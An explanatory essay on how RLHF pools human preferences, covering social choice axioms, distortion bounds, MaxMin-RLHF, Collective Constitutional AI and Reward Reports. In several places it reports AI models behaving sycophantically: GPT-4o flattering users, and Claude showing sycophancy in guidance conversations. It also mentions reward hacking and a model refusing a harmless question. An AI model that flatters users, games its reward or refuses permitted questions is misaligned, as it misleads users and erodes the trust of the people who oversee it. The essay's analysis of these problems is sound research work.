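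More data wouldn't fix this, because the proof already assumes the model has every rater's complete ranking. The assumption of fixed features is more open to question, since developers can also train the network that produces them. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when the model can give any answer any score.

They propose a rule that passes both tests. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then puts the answer with the highest count first if some set of weights allows this. It continues down the list in the same way and never contradicts a unanimous preference. They present the rule as theory and don't claim that it trains better assistants. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), reports an algorithm that learns a linear reward with fewer violations than Bradley-Terry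 on synthetic and real preferences.

Passing these tests doesn't protect minorities. When the only choices are the grant and essay answers, pairwise majority consistency requires the essay answer to win, because 80% of raters prefer it. A developer who worries about the low-income students needs a rule that accounts for how much they lose.

### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far the average user's benefit can fall below the best achievable. They call the ratio between the two the distortion, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. In their model, each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula:

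$$P(\text{choose } a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_a - u_b)}}$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are that person's benefits from $a$ and $b$, and $\beta$ is how reliably people pick what is better for them. With $\beta = 5$, someone who gets 1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$ picks $a$ 99.3% of the time. People choose less consistently when the options are close, so their votes contain some information about how strongly they feel. The votes in the grant example lack this information because those raters always choose consistently.

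That information is incomplete. For example, suppose $\beta = 5$, and 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer $a$ and 0 from any other answer, while 80% get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from each of the others. Answer $a$ wins about half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Each of the other answers also wins about half of its comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison, we can't tell from the data that $a$ has an average benefit of 0.2 and the others only 0.08.

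From cases like this, Gölz and colleagues derive a limit on every possible method. When each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$. If people make several comparisons, the limit still applies to a wide range of voting rules, including the Borda count.

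Nash learning from human feedback, a method that uses no reward model, achieves this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers would win, on average, at least half of the comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. RLHF does worse. Even with no penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion for $\beta = 5$ is only guaranteed to stay below about 6.4. With a limit on how far the assistant may move, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$.

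The exponential case arises when the comparisons include answers that the assistant will rarely give. Suppose 97% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer $c$, 0.2 from $a$ and nothing from $b$, while 3% get 1 from $b$ and nothing from the others. With $\beta = 5$, $b$ beats $c$ 3.6% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 3.2% of the time. If nearly all the pooled comparisons involve $c$, the reward model scores $b$ above $a$. This does no harm as long as the assistant can answer $c$. But if the original model almost never gave that answer and the KL limit keeps it rare, RL moves the assistant to $b$, which helps only the 3% and has an average benefit of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for $a$.

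These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues didn't measure the distortion of any deployed assistant. The exponential result also depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model gives. The researchers leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the two match. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having people compare the model's own answers.

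A method can also have low distortion and still serve one group badly. Nash learning would choose the essay answer too, because that answer wins 80% of comparisons. The average benefit would be 6.0 instead of 6.8, a distortion of only 1.13, but low-income students would lose most of the benefit the assistant could have given them.

### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to protect such groups, and their experiments show how quickly a single reward model stops representing a minority. They used GPT-4 to imitate raters from two groups with different preferences, trained one reward model on the pooled ratings, and tested how well it predicted each group's choices.

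| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so at a ratio of only 2:1 the model was already useless for the minority.

Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group without being told who belongs to which. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. In their tests, it had sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds. During RL, it keeps checking which group is worst off under the current policy and trains the assistant on that group's reward:

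$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_g(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the grant example, the worst-off group gets 6 from the grant answer and 2 from the essay answer, so this rule selects the grant answer.

GPT-4 also judged the trained assistants by the same two groups' standards. MaxMin's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. With a single reward model trained on ten times as many majority raters as minority raters, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. With a single model trained on equal numbers, they were 56% and 52%. This is the fairer comparison, because the paper describes equal groups when it explains how MaxMin learned its reward models. MaxMin still did better for both groups, but the test used only 50 prompts and no human raters.

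The method also has to compare the groups' scores, so it has the common-scale problem from the ambulance example. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the developer has to choose one for each group. The number of groups also matters, because a group of any size can steer the training whenever its score is lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues used two groups because that was the number they had created.

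### One assistant per person

Developers could go further and adapt the assistant to each user. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI argued that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". It already let people write their own instructions, and announced that they would be able to choose from several default personalities.

To find out how much people differ, researchers need ratings they can trace to individuals. PRISM, a dataset of individualised feedback on language models, was built for this purpose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces another such dataset, Community Alignment, and argues that the usual ways of collecting ratings can't reveal some preferences. This can happen when both answers in a pair take the same approach. If a rater wants a blunt reply but sees two polite ones, neither choice records that preference,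 however many raters the developer hires.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* mentions personalisation within bounds and doesn't recommend satisfying every preference that such data reveal. Personal reward models work well for matters such as tone and length, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. They are less suitable for the behaviour that caused trouble in GPT-4o. A model fitted to a user who likes flattery would reward flattery, and one fitted to an angry user might reward responses that encourage the anger.

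### Rules from the public

Another option is to let people agree on rules instead of rating answers. This approach builds on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, called a constitution. RL then uses these comparisons in place of human ratings of harmlessness.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the list. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had given unusable data in pilots. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements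 after removing duplicates, offensive statements and demands that training couldn't meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the product of the groups' levels of agreement:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose two-thirds of participants are in the first group. If statement A is supported by 95% of the first group and 55% of the second, its overall support is 82%. Statement B, supported by 80% of each group, has slightly less overall support but scores 0.64, while A scores only 0.52. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the threshold at about 0.72. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose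 the response that is most respectful."

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, the public's model declined to give political opinions more often, so its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every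 political group.

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On the other scale, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just significant. The paper's table labels this scale harmfulness but its text calls it harmlessness, so it is unclear which model the gap favours.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that public input changed the model, and many consultations lack such evidence. Most of the measured changes were small, perhaps because the constitutions overlapped so much. The process left out people outside the US, and participants weren't asked what should happen when two principles conflict, so the model had to settle such conflicts itself.

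*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. The product protects the two groups that the program identified from people's votes, but not a smaller group whose members are spread across both. The principle about disabilities got in because enough other people supported it.

### Should developers write the principles themselves?

A developer can also write the constitution without asking the public, as Anthropic did for the version in this comparison. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles are more transparent than ratings, because the public can read and debate them, while nobody can see the values behind thousands of choices by paid raters. Principles can also protect people whom other raters would outvote. A rule that students should hear about financial aid they may qualify for would protect the low-income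 students even if they made up only 1% of raters.

The GPT-4o episode also supports this argument. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the testers who sensed a problem knew the document well. But users' pooled reactions favoured the flattering model.

But the same episode shows that a written principle achieves little if the rewards contradict it. The Model Spec was already in force when the thumbs signal changed the model's behaviour. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights of the reward signals or describes the people whose judgements shaped the main one, so outsiders can read the rules but can't check how much they affect training. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

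The other objection is that a few employees of a company decide how an assistant treats hundreds of millions of people. They don't represent the public, though they may know more about the technology, and their employer has a commercial interest in the result. Publishing the principles lets people object to them but doesn't oblige the company to listen.

Written principles seem better suited than ratings to setting limits, such as not encouraging a user's anger, because a limit shouldn't depend on how many raters like answers that break it. Within those limits, ratings are more useful for learning which explanations people understand or how long an answer should be. The developer still has to check how the trained assistant behaves in conversations where flattery is most likely. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog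 in May 2026, Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier had found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality.

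## Reward Reports: putting the choices on record

OpenAI has described the kinds of reward signal behind GPT-4o but not their weights, and outsiders learned Facebook's point values only from leaked documents. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes making such choices visible through a form on which designers record what a system optimises, why, and for whom. Designers fill in a first version before launch and revise it as they learn how the system behaves in use. The form also suits systems that don't use RL, as long as their operators keep retraining them on new data.

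### What goes on the form

| Section | What the designer writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the quantities in the reward, other quantities to watch, and known ways to fail |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests are involved, whose are out of scope, and how people can contest decisions |
| Implementation | The reward and how the designer set its weights, the measurements, the data and the algorithm |
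| Evaluation | Tests before launch, and how well they predict behaviour in real use |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, which events require an early revision, and a log of all changes |

In the stakeholders section, designers list the other people whose interests are involved and explain what part those people will play in later versions. They also name anyone the system deals with whose interests they have left out. The ambulance service would have to list the woman across town or say that it had left her out. But a designer who has never thought of her will do neither, and can complete the form without asking any residents.

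If the reward combines several terms, the designer explains how they chose the scaling. For the sepsis reward, the researchers would honestly have had to write that they tried several values until training went well. Under recourse, the designer describes how users and others can challenge what the system does.

The form also separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward or help to tune the system, from oversight metrics, which the operator only monitors. The ambulance service could keep rewarding short drives while monitoring the longest wait in each district. It would have to explain why it left that wait out of the reward despite considering it important enough to monitor.

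Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model's recommended uses, test results and known ethical problems. Nathan Lambert, who helped design Reward Reports, points out in Hugging Face's course unit *Brief introduction to RL documentation* that developers write these cards when they create a model, so the cards go out of date as the system around it changes. A model card also leaves out what somebody actually uses the model for. If two navigation apps used the same traffic model, one to minimise travel time and the other to minimise fuel, they would share a model card but have different Reward Reports.

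### An imaginary freeway exit

The most detailed example is hypothetical. Project Flow is a research project that uses deep RL to control simulated traffic. Gilbert and colleagues imagine that Caltrans, California's transport department, uses it at a freeway exit near Oakland and Berkeley. Self-driving cars that join the scheme receive advice on lanes and acceleration. By driving smoothly, they keep the ordinary cars around them from bunching into stop-and-go waves. The reward at each step is

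$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

Here $v(t)$ is the overall speed of the traffic and $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car $i$ and the vehicle in front, $h_{\max}$ is one second, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Traffic at the desired speed earns 25 points per step, and traffic at 15 metres per second earns 15. A car following half a second behind the vehicle in front reduces the reward by 0.05 points, and even a gap of zero reduces it by only 0.1, the same as slowing the traffic by 0.1 metres per second.

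The brief entry on weights records that stakeholders agreed on the parameters "according to specific desired behaviors", but it doesn't identify those stakeholders or give a reason for penalizing tailgating so lightly.

Because the formula is on record, a reader can test it. It has no penalty for a collision; a crash only ends the simulated run, so the system stops earning points. Without discounting, half an hour of free-flowing traffic followed by a crash scores as much as a crash-free hour at half the desired speed, and far more than an hour of standstill, which earns nothing. Knox and colleagues found the same wrong ranking in most of the driving rewards they tested, yet the list of known failure modes omits it. A reader can also catch plain errors. The report gives an hour-long run 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds each, when it should have 18,000.

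The log of changes tells an invented story:

| Date in 2021 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Caltrans starts a trial and agrees to meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks |
| 14 February | Traffic flows less well than in simulation, so engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the system |
| 1 April | Caltrans reports that the system holds back diesel vehicles. Officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but don't change the reward, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased |
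| 15 May | Officials note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit |
| 12 June | Residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the log, trace the problem to the system and set up a task force |

The log helps the officials connect noise in one city with a side effect they had recorded ten weeks earlier. But they had watched the diesel figures for those ten weeks without acting. Under the report, a "significant" shift in an oversight metric can trigger a review, but the agencies are to agree later on what counts as significant.

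Emeryville's residents became stakeholders only after they complained. Only Oakland and Berkeley had a formal right to contest the system's performance, so the residents had to complain to cities they didn't live in. Gilbert and colleagues invented both the problem and the account of how it was discovered, so the example can't show that real officials would keep such a log or consult it.

### Two real systems

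The report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, covers a real system and is much vaguer. The researchers wrote it with help from Meta's team and updated it in January 2023. The entry on reward details describes the reward as "based on minimizing safety risk" and gives no formula or weights. The field on how Meta measures the parts of the reward is blank. Meta hadn't disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and users had no direct recourse beyond voting down a message and commenting on it.

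Filling in the form still revealed a problem with the user feedback that Meta planned to use for retraining. Users reacted positively to the largest version of the chatbot only about 4% of the time, and each kind of complaint was even rarer. The researchers warn that people may react only to the best and worst messages, so the chatbot could be much less helpful or more offensive than the feedback indicates.

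MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, gets a much clearer report. It ranks films by

$$0.9 \times \text{predicted rating} + 0.1 \times \text{popularity}$$

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Moving a film from least to most popular is therefore worth a ninth of the full range of predicted ratings. The stated reason for the mix is evidence that it improves user satisfaction. The report also places film producers out of scope, on the grounds that the site is too small to affect them much. Readers can disagree with either choice because they can see both the choice and the reason. But MovieLens belongs to academics who had already published its history, so they had little to hide.

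### Four choices that can cause harm

Designers choose more than the reward formula. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), the policy paper that introduced Reward Reports, links four design choices to four risks.

A designer first decides how far ahead the system plans. A self-driving car that looks only a few metres ahead may learn to slam on the brakes at every stop sign. One that plans for junctions miles away may crawl along to save fuel and anger the drivers behind it. A longer horizon also lets the system influence more of what people do. A video app that plans beyond the next click could learn to spot when users are about to leave and show them something to keep them there. The paper calls this risk "inappropriate flow", meaning that information crosses boundaries people had reason to expect between roles or settings.

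Defining the reward brings a risk of reward hacking. Designers can look for it by removing one term of the reward at a time and observing how the trained behaviour changes. Several definitions may still work technically after this test but reflect different ideas of what the task is, so the policy paper recommends that designers also record the alternatives they rejected.

Designers also limit the information a system receives, usually to make learning easier. At a four-way stop, a self-driving car might consider only its distance from other vehicles and ignore where pedestrians are looking and drivers' hand signals. One such car is a nuisance, but a fleet covering a whole city could push officials to redesign roads around its sensors. The paper compares this to the history of jaywalking, in which pedestrians largely gave up control of the streets to cars. It calls the risk regulatory capture,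 a term economists normally use for agencies that serve the industry they are supposed to regulate.

The last choice is to train several agents that learn from one another. Each can respond to the others' strategies before any human regulator notices. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. The paper classifies this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs adapt to it.

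The categories overlap. When political parties on Facebook posted more attacks to suit the ranking, they were adapting to a badly chosen measure, so the case fits two of the four categories. The list is still useful because it covers problems that checking only the formula would miss. For example, a sepsis system can't follow a patient's wishes if it receives no information about them, whatever its reward.

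### Who would fill it in

Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to become part of outside oversight wherever RL affects safety, and eventually part of a certification procedure. The project's own material shows little sign of that. Its home page names no company that keeps a Reward Report, and the project team writes that many questions remain about which applications the form suits. The team planned a workshop at a conference on RL and decision-making, where they hoped to produce more examples and a list of improvements. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses the form as an example of documentation that continues after deployment.

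Lambert writes in the Hugging Face course that many of the most influential systems belong to private companies with little regulation, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public." But the public can record only what companies reveal, as the blank fields for BlenderBot 3 show.

Neither of the two founding papers tests whether the form leads to better rewards. Researchers could test this easily with Booth and colleagues' Hungry-Thirsty game by having half the participants fill in the form before choosing their four numbers. The case that the form would make reporting more complete is already stronger, because Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind nine driving papers for missing details, most of which belong in the form's implementation section.

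A company also has reasons to keep its answers vague. Under negligence law, a firm is liable if it acted irresponsibly when it could have foreseen and prevented harm. A report that lists known failure modes and rejected alternatives could help a claimant prove this. The policy paper presents this as a benefit and calls the reports "design receipts", but a company's lawyers would probably advise it to write as little as possible. Publishing exact weights could also help people game the system, as Facebook users did by posting full stops as comments.

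Candour has some legal advantages too. A careful report could show that the designers took reasonable precautions, or that a city approved a system despite a documented risk. Under strict liability, where the producer pays for harm regardless of fault, claiming ignorance helps less. But these advantages are uncertain, and the company has to pay for the report up front. It would have less to lose if its competitors had to be equally open.

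### What standards and the law require

IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, covers the stage before anyone writes a reward function. An organisation that follows it studies how people will use a product, asks stakeholders what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements for the engineers. This demands more than a Reward Report's question about stakeholders. But the standard applies to every kind of system, so the engineers still have to work out how to turn the ranked values into reward weights.

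The EU's AI Act comes closer to a binding Reward Report. It became law in 2024, after Gilbert and colleagues had cited it as a draft. Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. Providers must also explain their main design choices and describe relevant changes over the system's life. An RL system's reward function is plainly what the system is designed to optimise for, although the annex doesn't use the word "reward". It is less clear whether providers must give the function's exact weights.

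The Act's high-risk uses include dispatching ambulances but not ordinary social media feeds, whose disclosure duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, have had to document what their models are designed to optimise for since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as ambulance dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

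Providers must give this documentation to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A regulator could find out that an ambulance system ignores waiting times in outlying districts, but the people who live there could not look it up.

### From a record to a right

One objection to such documentation is that it gives affected people no power. Facebook could have published its 30-to-1 ratio between comments and likes and still kept it for years. Operators also control what goes into the record. In the freeway example, Caltrans decides whether to include comments from the public. Even the recourse field may not help affected people, because an operator can validly fill it in with "none".

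Gilbert and colleagues reply that people can't contest a choice they don't know about. To win a lawsuit, residents whose house prices fell because of a self-driving fleet would have to connect the fleet's behaviour to a decision somebody made. A dated record of the reward, the alternatives and the known risks would help them make that connection. It would also help regulators and civil society groups, who have more time and expertise than most residents.

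This is a good argument for keeping records, though people can sometimes object without them. Emeryville's residents could hear the traffic themselves, and Milli and colleagues measured the effects of Twitter's ranking without the company's help. But outsiders can rarely find out on their own which term or weight caused the harm, so they rarely know what to demand instead.

The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects the person asking. The woman across town was never the subject of a decision; she waited longer because an ambulance went to somebody else. Her complaint is about the formula behind thousands of dispatches, and she needs a way to challenge that formula as a whole.

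The form can include such a right. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a new version could be required when a defined group of stakeholders uses its power to demand an audit. The designer can leave this out, but a law or contract could make it compulsory. At the imaginary freeway exit, the right would mean giving Emeryville a seat at the meetings held every six weeks and setting a level of diesel traffic at which Caltrans had to change the reward or switch the system off.
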